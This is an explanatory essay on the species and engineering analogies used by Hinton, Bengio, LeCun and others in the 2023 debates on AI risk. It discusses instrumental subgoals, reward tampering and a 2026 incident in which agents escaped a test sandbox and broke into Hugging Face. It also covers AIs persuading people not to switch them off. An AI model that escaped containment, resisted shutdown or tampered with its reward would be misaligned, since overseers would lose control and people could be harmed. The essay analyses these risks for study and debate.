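# The smarter-species and safe-aircraft comparisons in the 2023 public debates on AI risk

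## The two comparisons and the people who made them

In 2023 several of the best-known researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) argued in public over whether people could keep control of machines more intelligent than themselves. Much of the argument rested on two comparisons. Those who used the species comparison argued that AI smarter than humans would displace or control humans, as smarter species have done to others. Those who used the engineering comparison argued that people would make AI safe by design, testing and correction, as they did with aircraft and cars.

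Superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms humans across a wide range of tasks, did not exist in 2023. Forecasters had to reason from things that did exist, and their forecasts depended heavily on which things they chose. Someone who starts from species expects a failure of control to be final, since the losing species gets no second attempt, while someone who starts from aircraft expects many failures, most of them early, that each teach engineers something. The practical advice differs for the same reason, because building, watching and repairing is a sensible policy only if someone can still make repairs after the first bad failure.

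### The debaters

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science. They won it for work that made deep neural networks a central part of computing, according to ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019). A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. A training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections over many examples until the outputs score well, so programmers do not write the network's behaviour line by line. ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought the subject to the general public in late 2022, runs on a neural network.

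Hinton is a professor at the University of Toronto who also worked part-time at Google for a decade. In the spring of 2023 he said that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. Hamilton (2023), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*, reported that Hinton now thought they were very close to doing so and asked, "How do we survive that?" Bengio teaches at the University of Montreal and founded Mila, a research institute in Quebec. LeCun, a professor at New York University, was also chief AI scientist at Meta, the company that owns Facebook. Kahn (2023), in *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’*, notes that LeCun's father was an aeronautical engineer, which helps explain LeCun's choice of examples. Hinton and Bengio, both friends of LeCun, know how neural networks work, but he suggested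 to Kahn that they suffered from a failure of imagination.

Max Tegmark and Melanie Mitchell joined them in the public debates. Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Mitchell is a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems. Her doctoral work was a computer program that makes analogies, so she had a professional interest in the form of argument that all the debaters were using.

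None of the three prize-winners has changed sides since. LeCun has left Meta for his own company, AMI Labs, and is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, now speaks of humans creating "alien beings", a variation on the species comparison. He also joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. In November 2026, CBS News quoted Bengio in the headline *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

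### The dispute in 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, in March 2023. In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, the Future of Life Institute, Tegmark's organisation, called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio co-signed on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. Hinton did not sign. The two ways of thinking never belonged wholly to separate camps, and the letter contains both. One of its questions is whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", which is close to the species comparison, but its remedies are an engineer's: shared safety protocols, audits, certification and outside experts.

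On 1 May Hinton confirmed that he had left Google the week before, Korn reported in *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology’s ‘dangers’*. Hinton said he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on his employer. He denied that he had left to criticise the company and said it had acted "very responsibly", according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023).

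A second public statement followed on 30 May, calling in a single sentence for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories, and notes that no leaders from Meta had signed. Two weeks later, at a Meta event in Paris, LeCun called the idea that people might accidentally build a superintelligence that escapes their control "preposterous".

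At the Munk Debate on 22 June, held at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto, Bengio and Tegmark argued for the resolution that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and LeCun and Mitchell argued against it (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI* page, 2023). Hinton was not on the stage. In the technical sense used here, an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. This is wider than the wording of the May statement, and would include a world in which people live on indefinitely under the control of machines. In the autumn the quarrel moved to social media and turned mainly to regulation and whether companies should publish their models for anyone to use.

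### How an argument from analogy works

Someone arguing from analogy observes that a new case shares certain features with a known case, and concludes that the new case also has some further feature of the known one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives roughly this form and notes that it fits both good and bad analogies. Nobody has found a general rule for identifying the good ones.

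Suppose a walker's old boots kept water out, so the walker buys a new pair expecting the same. The new boots match the old ones in brand, colour, price and waterproof lining, but only the lining gives a reason to expect dry feet. Without it, more likenesses, such as the laces or the shop, would not improve the prediction. A single difference can also ruin the prediction if it interferes with the lining, as a row of stitching through it would.

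The philosopher Mary Hesse made this a requirement in 1966, saying that the shared features must be causally connected to the feature that the arguer carries over. Thomas Reid's 1785 argument for life on other planets fails this requirement. Reid observed that the other planets, like Earth, circle the sun and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. He concluded that they might well have inhabitants. His observations are correct, but he had no explanation of how moons or rotation would produce inhabitants.

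Hesse's requirement may be too strict as a rule for all reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites Benjamin Franklin, who in 1749 listed twelve likenesses between lightning and laboratory electricity and predicted that lightning, too, would be drawn to metal points. Franklin knew of no causal link between those likenesses and the attraction to points, but his prediction was correct because lightning is electricity. He also asked for an experiment to test it. Forecasts about superhuman AI have no similarly easy test, so it is fair to ask for a causal link in both comparisons.

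In *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) defines an analogy as the same system of relations connecting different things, however little those things resemble each other. A computer program's lack of physical resemblance to an animal or an aircraft is therefore no objection to either comparison. The species comparison concerns the relation between a more intelligent party and a less intelligent one. Karina Vold, a philosopher of science and technology, illustrated it to Mannie (2023) by saying that humans are only a little smarter than gorillas, yet that small margin was enough to let humans decide whether gorillas live or die. It is open to dispute whether intelligence alone gave humans this power or whether it also took other things that evolution gave them, such as a need for land and food. If it took those other things, a machine might have the intelligence and lack the rest.

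In the engineering comparison, aircraft and AI are both complicated, dangerous machines that people design and build, and AI is expected to become safe eventually, as aircraft did. Aircraft became safe through iterative refinement, in which engineers build a version, find its faults and correct them in the next. This process works only if the faults appear in time and the machine does nothing to hide them. The second condition has never been tested with aircraft, because no aircraft hides its faults.

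A *reference class* is the set of past cases from which a forecaster predicts a new one. Every new case belongs to several such classes. A friend's new restaurant is a restaurant, a small business and the latest of your friend's ventures, and the failure rate may be different in each of those sets. Superhuman AI would be both a new intelligence on the planet and a product that a company designed and sold. To prefer one of these classes over the other, a forecaster needs a view about what caused the outcomes in it.

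Arguments from analogy also differ in how much they are meant to prove. Some are meant to show that a conclusion is probable, others only that it deserves serious attention. Vold signed the extinction statement and still thought it "much more likely that everything's going to be fine". Egan reports in *Godfather of AI* that Hinton has gone further, putting the chance that AI eventually wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. Showing that aircraft are the better analogy would be a decent reply to someone who thinks extinction likely, but a poor one to Vold, because even the worse of two analogies can justify precautions when everyone could die. LeCun, who says he is not worried at all, has to show that the species comparison gives almost no reason for concern.

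### Where a machine's goals come from

Whether intelligence leads to control and whether a machine would hide its faults both depend on the machine's goals. A *goal* here is an outcome that a system's behaviour reliably steers towards, whether or not anyone wrote it down. Even a thermostat has a goal in this sense, since the word doesn't imply feelings or consciousness. *Alignment* is the match between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intend. A machine can get its goals by three routes, and much of the 2023 dispute arose because people had different routes in mind.

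The designer may write an AI's goal directly, as in a conventional chess program, which has the value of winning in its code. LeCun would like advanced AI to work this way throughout. In the TIME interview *Yann LeCun*, he proposed to hard-wire a system's objectives so that it could not, by construction, produce an output that broke them. He calls this design objective-driven AI, meaning a system that acts only by planning to satisfy set objectives within built-in constraints. The obvious danger is that someone writes the wrong objective. Bengio gave Mannie the example of an AI that is told to fix climate change and designs a virus that kills much of humanity, because the instruction left unclear what counted as harm. LeCun thinks the difficulty is manageable and compares it to drafting laws for people.

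A system may instead learn a goal in training. Training strengthens whatever tendency produces good scores, which may not be the one the trainer intended. A dog that gets a biscuit every time it comes back may learn to run off so that it can come back. The developers of a neural network run the same risk, and they cannot yet reliably work out a network's goals from the strengths of its connections. A goal learned this way, which nobody specified, may closely match the intended one while conditions resemble those of training, then differ from it when conditions change.

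Finally, a system may adopt an *instrumental subgoal*, which is something it pursues because it helps with many other goals, such as staying in operation or gaining resources. Money plays this role for people with very different aims. Hinton's example is control, which he described to Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He’s Built*, as a "very general subgoal that helps with almost all goals". A system that plans well enough can find such a subgoal even if no designer wrote it and no training run rewarded it directly.

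A *dominance drive* is a wish to rank above or control others for its own sake, as found in some social animals. Because it serves no further goal, a machine could get one only from its designer or its training. LeCun argues that machines need not have this drive. He may be entirely right, but that would not refute Hinton's point, because a machine could take control as a means to another goal without wanting control for its own sake. Hinton's point does require the system to already have some goal that control would serve. In June 2023, Bengio suggested to Mannie that AI be built without goals, on the model of an impartial scientist that answers questions and cannot act in the world by itself.

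These distinctions matter in interpreting an incident from July 2026, when AI agents, systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step direction, escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to hold them, were "leaky and horribly designed". On his account, the testers supplied the goal and the fault was in the sandboxes, which better engineers can fix. Hinton, speaking to Egan about this and similar escapes, expected smarter systems to show "more and more complex intentions" and to become more able to escape. Both men can be right if the agents broke into Hugging Face as a means to their assigned task, since they would have been pursuing the goal they were given by a dangerous method that nobody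 had told them to use.

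## Hinton's claim that the less intelligent rarely control the more intelligent

The best-known wording of the species comparison comes from a television interview with Hinton. On 2 May 2023, a day after confirming that he had left Google, he told CNN's Jake Tapper that an AI much smarter than people would be very good at manipulating them, because it would have learned how from people. Korn's *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’ decided he had to ‘blow the whistle’* quotes his next remark, that there are "very few examples" of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. Hinton said almost the same thing that day to The World, a US radio programme, where Deseret News reported him concluding that it was "not clear we're going to be able to control it".

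The next day Hinton spoke by video link at EmTech Digital, MIT Technology Review's conference. When the interviewer, Will Douglas Heaven, asked why engineers could not simply build in guard rails, Hinton told him to imagine a two-year-old who dislikes some things his father does and makes rules for him. According to the transcript in Coconote's *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future*, Hinton thought the father could probably live with the rules and still go where he wanted.

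Later versions were blunter. By mid-June, Leslie (2023), in *FLASHPOINTS #12*, was quoting Hinton as saying that he didn't know *any* examples. In 2026, on the podcast Big Technology, Hinton asked the host, Alex Kantrowitz, how many cases he knew of a much less smart thing controlling a much smarter one. Kantrowitz answered "Zero", according to *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, an essay on the interview. "Very few" is the better version because it is easier to defend and gives readers reason to examine the exceptions and what made them possible.

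### Why Hinton expected machines to overtake brains

For most of his career, Hinton thought that computer models were worse than brains and that improving them was a way to learn about brains. GPT-4 helped to change his mind. He estimated that it had about a trillion connections, compared with 100 trillion in a human brain, yet held perhaps a thousand times as much knowledge as any one person. He concluded that backpropagation, the standard training procedure, might be a better way to learn than whatever the brain uses. Backpropagation starts from the gap between a network's output and the correct one, then works backwards through the network to find whether making each connection slightly stronger or weaker would have narrowed the gap.

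His other reason was that digital systems can share what they learn. A company can load one trained network's connection strengths onto any number of machines. If 10,000 copies each study a different part of the data, each can work out how its strengths should change, and all of them can then apply the average of those changes. The copies stay identical, and each benefits from all 10,000 parts. People can't share knowledge this way, so if Hinton learns a lot about quantum mechanics, getting someone else to understand it is what he calls "a long, painful process" in Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. He compared a doctor who has seen a thousand patients with one who has seen 100 million and would notice patterns that the first never could.

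In his last years at Google, Hinton worked on what he called mortal computing, using chips that would hold the connection strengths in the hardware itself, as a brain does. Such a machine might run on thirty watts instead of a megawatt, but nobody could copy its knowledge, and each new one would have "to go to school", he told Rothman. He came to think, with regret, that machines whose knowledge can be copied might be more powerful. Their knowledge can also be kept after the hardware is gone, since anyone who has stored the connection strengths can run them on another computer.

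Developers do train large networks by pooling knowledge in roughly this way. That supports a claim about learning, but having seen 100 million patients does not by itself make a system harder to control. The gorilla comparison makes the link to control clearer. An unarmed person alone in a forest has no power over a gorilla. Humans decide what happens to gorillas because they pass on what they learn, and a hunter with a rifle is using the work of thousands of strangers. If pooled knowledge gave humans this control, a system that pools knowledge faster has more of the same advantage.

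### Turing, Russell and Ngo

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, raised the same worry in 1951. In a lecture titled *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he said that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them at some stage "to take control". In a BBC talk that year, he compared this to being superseded by the pig or the rat. He also considered keeping the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Hinton doubts that this would work. In October 2023 he told the television programme 60 Minutes that advanced systems would be able to talk people out of switching them off, because they would have learned persuasion from every novel and all of Machiavelli (Hogg 2023, *Rogue AI will learn to ‘manipulate people’*).

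Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, named the "gorilla problem" in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). The ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas now survive only if humans let them. The problem is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside much more intelligent machines. Russell considered the question open, and he spent much of the book on a way of designing machines that might solve the problem.

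The AI researcher Richard Ngo gave the fullest statement of this argument, which he called the "second species argument", in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020). It has four steps: people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves; those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals; their goals will conflict with human goals; and they will therefore gain control of humanity's future. Hinton's sentence to Tapper includes nothing like the second and third steps, which concern the AIs' goals.

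### From few examples to loss of control

Written out in full, Hinton's reasoning on CNN goes roughly as follows.

1. AI will become much more intelligent than humans.
2. In the pairs we know of, the much less intelligent party has very rarely controlled the much more intelligent one.
3. Whatever explains this in those pairs will also be true of humans and AI.
4. So humans will probably not control AI.

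Hinton's claim does not by itself show that AI would displace or control humans. Elephants are more intelligent than zebras, and zebras do not control them, but elephants do not rule zebras or wipe them out. An uncontrolled party threatens others only if its goals bring it into conflict with them. To reach that conclusion, Hinton also needs the premise that AI will have goals it can pursue better by taking control away from people.

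At EmTech the next day, Heaven objected that Hinton's argument was missing a step, since the machines would need some motivation of their own. Hinton called this "a very good point". He said that people have built-in goals, such as eating, avoiding injury and reproducing, because they evolved, and that they find these goals very hard to turn off. Digital systems, he said, did not evolve and have no such goals. Brown reports that Hinton worried someone would give these systems the ability to set their own subgoals, and that they would quickly adopt gaining control as one, which is his usual example of an instrumental subgoal.

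The argument depends mostly on this premise, which is about planning and doesn't draw on the record of species. The premise would be just as strong or weak if humans were the only animals that had ever lived. But taking control helps a system achieve a goal only if human control would get in the way of that goal. A system whose goal was to leave people in charge would not further it by taking over.

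### Babies, employers and parasites

Whether there are "very few" exceptions depends on what control means. In a strict sense, one party controls another if it can reliably make the other act as it wishes, even when the other is unwilling. In a looser sense, it only has to influence what the other does. Hinton's use of the word covers more than force. He told Rothman that an AI might exert control the way Donald Trump did in the invasion of the Capitol, which Trump could bring about "with words".

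A crying baby controls its parents in a loose sense, in that it can get them out of bed at night. This works because the parents already want the baby to be well. They still decide what the baby eats and where it lives, and a baby whose parents did not care would have no control over them.

Employers are a better example of the less able controlling the more able. A hospital manager who cannot perform an operation can tell surgeons when and where to operate, and they will comply even if they dislike the rota. The manager's power comes from pay, law, professional discipline and the supply of other surgeons who can judge the work. Hinton could fairly reply that he meant a much larger gap in intelligence than any between two people. Still, the example shows that a less able party can stay in control through institutions. Controlling AI this way would require checkers who understand its work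 and whom it cannot deceive or win over.

Parasites are the most difficult exception for Hinton's claim. Fungi of the genus *Ophiocordyceps* infect ants, drive them out of the nest and up a plant, and make them clamp their jaws onto it. The ant dies there and the fungus sheds its spores. The fungus has no brain and the ant gains nothing, so a far less intelligent organism controls a more intelligent one in the strict sense. Biologists know of many other parasites that alter their hosts' behaviour.

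The fungus controls the ant by acting directly on its body, not by outwitting it. AI developers have a comparable advantage because they can change any connection in a network, but the comparison overstates that advantage. The fungus's methods evolved over millions of years as natural selection eliminated versions that failed, whereas developers have had a few years and still cannot reliably determine a network's goals from its connections.

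### Evolved animals and designed machines

The species comparison draws on pairs of animals that evolved without either designing the other. AI developers intend to influence what AI will want, whereas gorillas' ancestors had no influence over what humans would want. Nature has no example of a less intelligent species making a more intelligent one. Dog breeding comes closest, since people turned the descendants of wolves into animals that are eager to please them, but in that case the more intelligent species shaped the less intelligent one.

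At EmTech, Hinton repeated a friend's comparison that does include a designer, in which genetic engineers have raised the IQ of grizzly bears to 65. The bears can now speak English and are useful for many things, and the engineers think they can raise their IQ to 210. The joke is slightly unfair because the engineers made the bears smarter but left their appetites in place, while AI, as Hinton said in the same talk, has no inherited appetites. His 2025 comparison of AI to a "cute tiger cub" has the same flaw, since people worry about tiger cubs because they know what grown tigers want.

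If people can choose an AI system's goals, then pairs of species in which neither chose the other's goals are a poor guide to what will happen with AI. This doesn't show that people will keep control, because developers may choose badly or training may produce goals they did not choose. If a much more intelligent system does end up with goals that conflict with ours, the record of species still gives little reason to expect that we could stop it.

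### What "more intelligent" means

The writer Ian Leslie raised a different objection in June 2023, that Hinton relied heavily on the idea of machines becoming "more intelligent" without saying what this meant. He pointed out that very clever people do very stupid things, and that cleverness does not correspond closely to judgement or creativity. He suggested that the truth might be more complicated than higher intelligences controlling lower ones.

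Leslie put the point to David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, where Mitchell also works. Krakauer called the comparison a category error, like saying that a car is a faster runner than a person. A Formula One car is faster on a flat surface, but a flight of stairs will stop it. He defined intelligence as doing the most with the least, as when Newton's laws replace long tables of planetary positions. Language models, he said, do the reverse by drawing on whole libraries. He called them "Wikipedia plus" and compared them to the IQ tests of a century ago, which mostly tested factual knowledge.

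That description is now badly out of date. AI systems have since solved open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, as Hinton mentioned in the 2026 podcast interview, and the answers were not in any library. The point about the stairs holds up better, because a system can far exceed people at mathematics and still be easy to control if it cannot plan, deceive or act outside its own computer. Hinton's claim would be clearer if he replaced "more intelligent" with the abilities that matter for control. He named several of them in 2023, including manipulating people and writing programs to get round restrictions. However, the point about the stairs does little to counter concerns about superhuman AI, which would have few such weaknesses.

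### Mothers and babies

At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton based a proposal on one exception, a mother controlled by her baby, which he called "the only model we have" of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. He said developers should therefore give AI "maternal instincts" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). "If it's not going to parent me," he said, "it's going to replace me." He wanted AI mothers rather than AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother" (TechCentral.ie, 2026).

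Hinton had already suggested in 2023 that people might be able to keep smarter machines "caring much more about people than they care about themselves", though he added "But maybe not", according to U of T News' *Why Geoffrey Hinton is worried about the future of AI*. He had also used a parent and child before, to make the opposite point. In his EmTech talk, a two-year-old could not control his father with rules. The baby in the Las Vegas example is no cleverer than that child, but it controls its mother without rules because she wants it to thrive. The EmTech comparison considered the father's skill at evading rules but not what he wanted for his child.

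Hinton also argued that the arrangement would last, because most superintelligent mothers would not want people to die and so would not want to get rid of the maternal instinct. *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* uses his own reasoning to challenge this. If any capable system will work out that it must survive, the essay argues, then survival is a reasoned conclusion while caring is only a preference from training, and survival will win when the two conflict. In Hinton's account, though, survival is a subgoal. A system that wanted above all to protect people would want to survive in order to protect them, and would have no reason to survive at their expense. Human mothers sometimes die for their children. The objection is much stronger against a system for which caring is only one of several goals, or whose training produced something that merely looks like caring.

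Another difficulty is that mothers are in charge of their babies. A baby can summon its mother but can't overrule her or decide where the family lives. Children eventually take over their own lives, but humans facing ever more capable machines might never do so. If Hinton's proposal worked, it would keep people safe but might not leave them in control, and permanent dependence could itself count as a drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

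LeCun replied on LinkedIn that Hinton was describing a simplified version of objective-driven AI, the design LeCun had advocated for years. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports that LeCun's guardrails would serve as the machine's equivalent of instincts. They would include empathy, subservience to humans, and many low-level rules, such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. LeCun noted that evolution gave many animals parental drives, and that as a side effect they may also protect helpless creatures of other species, including some they might otherwise eat. These cases are relevant to the comparison between species, though such protection is unreliable.

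Hinton and LeCun agreed more here than in 2023, since both now wanted to build caring into AI. They still disagreed about who should be in charge. LeCun listed subservience among his guardrails, while Hinton had just told the conference that keeping machines permanently subservient would not work.

In 2026 Hinton repeated the proposal at a summit in New York, where it set off an argument among cognitive scientists, according to TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026). On Big Technology he called for "intelligent design of these beings" and complained that the companies thought only about making their chatbots smarter (CEOInterviews, *Geoffrey Hinton on AI design*). In November he shared a stage in Toronto with Paul Christiano, another AI pioneer. Both warned about alignment and the shrinking time left to achieve it, according to Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026).

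In calling for AI to be designed with maternal instincts, Hinton concedes that people can, in principle, design an AI's goals. He had made the same concession at EmTech in 2023, when he said that "if we can put the goals in maybe it'll all be okay". He has never claimed to know how to do it. Entrepreneur reported that in Las Vegas he said he did not know how to create maternal instincts technically, only that researchers had to work on it. LeCun proposes writing the objectives into a new kind of system. The makers of a trained neural network cannot write in "care about people" directly. They would have to instil the instinct through training and then find a way to check that they had succeeded.

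## Bengio's argument from extinct species to AI with its own goals

Bengio explained in detail how a machine might come to have harmful goals, which Hinton had not done in his remark to Tapper. Bengio's May 2023 blog post, *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, is made up of numbered hypotheses, definitions and claims, and Hinton was among those who commented on the draft. The post hardly mentions animals. Bengio turned to extinct species in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, dated 24 June 2023, where he answered an imagined sceptic. He had faced sceptics at the Munk Debate two days earlier.

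### From brains to potentially rogue AI

Bengio began with the hypothesis that a machine can have human-level intelligence because brains are biological machines. Anyone who rejects this, he wrote, must either believe in some supernatural ingredient or deny that intelligence consists of computations that could run on other hardware. He also supposed that a computer able to learn as well as a person would become more intelligent than any person. Like Hinton, he pointed out that computers can copy themselves and pool what the copies learn. LeCun also expects machines to become more intelligent than people eventually, so he and Bengio disagree about later steps in the argument.

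An autonomous goal-directed entity, in Bengio's definition, sets its own goals, tries to achieve them and can act accordingly. "Its own goals" means less than it seems to, because he included subgoals of a goal that a person supplied. A machine can therefore have goals of its own while working faithfully on the task someone gave it. He defined a *potentially rogue AI* as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. He then made three claims:

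1. People could build a superintelligent AI that is autonomous and goal-directed, since they already know how to train less capable systems to pursue goals.
2. Such an AI would be potentially rogue unless its goals strictly included the well-being of humanity and the biosphere.
3. People could therefore build a potentially rogue AI as soon as they knew how to build a superintelligent one.

Bengio himself raised the objections that the possible harm might never happen, perhaps because engineers would learn to align such systems, and that people do not build everything they could. He agreed with both points, but replied that nobody yet knew how to align a superintelligent system well enough, that its greater power would amplify even a slight misalignment, and that people might build a dangerous one on purpose or without realising it.

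The three claims are hard to deny because they are so weak. "Potentially rogue" only means able to do catastrophic harm, so it takes little argument to show that a superintelligence with imperfect goals would qualify. Bengio called the second claim "basically a consequence" of his definitions. If we scaled the definition down to a single aircraft, every airline pilot would be potentially rogue. Passengers board anyway because they have good reason to think the pilot intends to land safely. Likewise, how much anyone should worry about AI depends on how likely it is to end up with harmful goals.

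### How a machine could acquire a harmful goal

The simplest way for an AI to get the goal of destroying humanity is for someone to give it that goal. Bengio thought that a few people would want to destroy humanity, out of hatred, delusion or religious conviction, but currently lack the means. A nuclear bomb takes huge resources and destroys one city, whereas anyone who can type could give instructions to an AI. In 2023, as a joke, someone had already told an AI agent called Chaos-GPT to destroy humanity, though it was far too incompetent to make a serious attempt. This danger does not depend on any fault in the AI, and an AI that did exactly what its user wanted would increase it.

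An AI could also cause harm that the people who set its task never intended, by pursuing an instrumental subgoal, a goal it adopts as a means to completing the task. Bengio imagined a military AI ordered to destroy an enemy's computer networks. It might work out that it needed more experience and data to do this well, and come to treat the enemy's people as obstacles. Another system might cover most of the planet with computers because extra computing power would help with its task.

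Bengio also discussed reward tampering, which he called wireheading. In reinforcement learning, developers give a system a numerical reward for good results and adjust the system so that it earns more. A system that could get into the computer that issues the reward might award itself the maximum. The name comes from experiments in which an animal presses a lever to send a current into the pleasure centre of its brain, and keeps pressing until it dies of hunger or thirst. Bengio feared that such an AI would do anything to keep the reward coming, including stopping people from repairing the fault. The comparison with the animal suggests a milder outcome, since the animal harmed only itself. To be dangerous, the AI would have to care about its future rewards and plan to protect them, which the animal did not do.

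Bengio's main analogy here was with corporations. Society wants them to provide useful goods without doing harm, but it gives them the more measurable aim of making a profit within the law. Corporations find loopholes, and the powerful ones lobby to change the law. This comparison is in some respects better than the one with gorillas, because people created corporations and chose their aims but still got behaviour they did not want. It is also more hopeful because, as Bengio acknowledged, people have responded with antitrust and environmental laws. They could do so because a corporation is made up of people whom a court can fine or imprison.

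Bengio's last route to AI with its own goals was competition among developers. Thousands of them make small changes to AI systems, keep the versions that perform best and copy one another's successes. He expected this to favour systems that are more autonomous, and so better at learning and deceiving. If it did, AI could acquire something like the appetites that evolution gave animals, which Hinton had said digital systems lack. But the outcome depends on who does the selecting, as it did when people bred dogs. A company will drop an AI that openly disobeys it, so competition would spread a harmful goal only if the goal was profitable or nobody noticed it.

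### Extinct species as evidence

In the FAQ, Bengio used the species comparison to answer three objections. One was that developers could make AI safe by designing it in our image. He replied that such an AI would certainly have a goal of self-preservation, "which amounts to creating a new species". Small differences between its goals and ours could then be as dangerous to us as our goals were to the species we drove extinct.

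Another objection was that goals are inseparable from intelligence, so nobody could give an intelligent machine a goal that conflicts with its basic instruction not to harm people. Bengio granted that people cannot easily switch off compassion, though a minority ignore it. But he argued that people readily adopt an employer's goals, and that researchers routinely change the goals of learning machines, which is how a program can have winning at Go as its only goal. He then borrowed Stuart Russell's example of gorillas, which people are driving to extinction as a side effect of pursuing other things, such as profit, without wishing them harm.

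The sceptic also asked why AI would have instincts for survival and domination. Bengio answered that someone might program a survival goal, or that survival and power might emerge as instrumental subgoals. He also cited past cases in which smarter species had "inadvertently" wiped out less smart ones, namely other hominids and more than 900 species in the last 500 years.

In all three answers, an AI is like a new species only if it has a goal, usually survival, as well as intelligence. As with Hinton's claim, the history of species is evidence only about what happens once goals conflict.

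His figure agrees with the Red List, the International Union for Conservation of Nature's (IUCN) record of the extinction risk of each species it has assessed. In 2019 the list had 873 extinctions since 1500 among 105,732 species, according to the World Economic Forum's *Over a quarter of species measured are at risk of extinction* (2019). *A Portrait of Extinction*, an analysis of the list's data, now counts 951 extinct species, including those added in July 2026. The list then covered 175,909 species, according to Artensterben's *2026: IUCN lists 15 more animal species as extinct*, so the share is about 0.54 per cent, or one species in 185. It has fallen from 0.83 per cent in 2019 only because assessors have since added 70,000 species, nearly all of them still alive.

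The true share is probably higher. The IUCN lists a species as extinct only when there is no reasonable doubt that the last individual has died, and some species vanish before anyone has described them. Zoologists named the little bettong, an Australian marsupial, in 2025, although it may have died out around 1960. Birds are a better guide because specialists have assessed nearly all of them. The list has 164 extinct birds, or about 1.5 per cent of the 11,185 assessed species given in Down To Earth's *SOE 2026 extinction tracker*. Freshwater molluscs have lost 2.2 per cent of their species. Many more species may follow, since the IUCN now considers 50,633 of 180,090 assessed species, or 28 per cent, threatened, according to Hooray News' *Sei Whales Got a Promotion, Though Not to Corner Office Status* (2026).

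Most species have survived 500 years alongside a far more intelligent one. However, the 1.5 per cent figure is not an estimate of the chance that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity. Many species have survived because they live where people want little. Humans live on the best land and run the power stations and factories, which an AI with ambitious plans would want.

### Intelligence or competition for resources

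The Red List totals do not show how many of these species died out because of organisms with little intelligence, but the worst-affected genera (groups of closely related species) give a rough minimum. *A Portrait of Extinction* attributes the decline of four genera of Pacific and Hawaiian land snails, which include 80 extinct species, to habitat clearance and introduced predatory snails. Another 15 extinct species are fish from a single lake in the Philippines, which disappeared after invasive species arrived. These 95 species are a tenth of all the extinct species listed, and invaders of very modest intelligence caused at least some of the losses.

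Wiping out a species doesn't require high intelligence. The chytrid fungus, which infects the skin of amphibians, has wiped out frogs on several continents, and rats from ships have eaten the eggs and chicks of island birds. Introduced cats and foxes, which hunted marsupials, were among the main causes of Australia's loss of more than 40 mammal species since Europeans settled there. In Indonesia a virus is now killing wild pigs, and in December 2026 the IUCN moved one of them, the Sulawesi babirusa, from Vulnerable to Critically Endangered. Bengio had made this point elsewhere in the FAQ, writing that even a virus, "the least intelligent entity", could destroy humanity.

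In his defence, people carried most of these invaders across the oceans, which no other animal could have done. They released the rosy wolfsnail on Pacific islands to control another introduced snail that was damaging crops, but it also ate the native snails. This is a good example of a more intelligent species inadvertently causing extinctions.

The cases closest to Bengio's argument involve competition for a resource. Parreys' thermal snail lived only in Romania's Lake Pețea, which was fed by warm springs. In 2014 the lake dried up almost completely because people had pumped out too much groundwater, and the last captive snail died in June 2016, according to Artensterben. Nobody wanted to get rid of the snail. People were intelligent enough to build pumps, but they used them because they wanted the water, and an equally intelligent species with no use for groundwater would have left the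 snail alone. The conflict arose from competition for water, and the snail lost because people were more powerful. Human power comes largely from intelligence, but a species can be deadly without any, as the chytrid fungus is.

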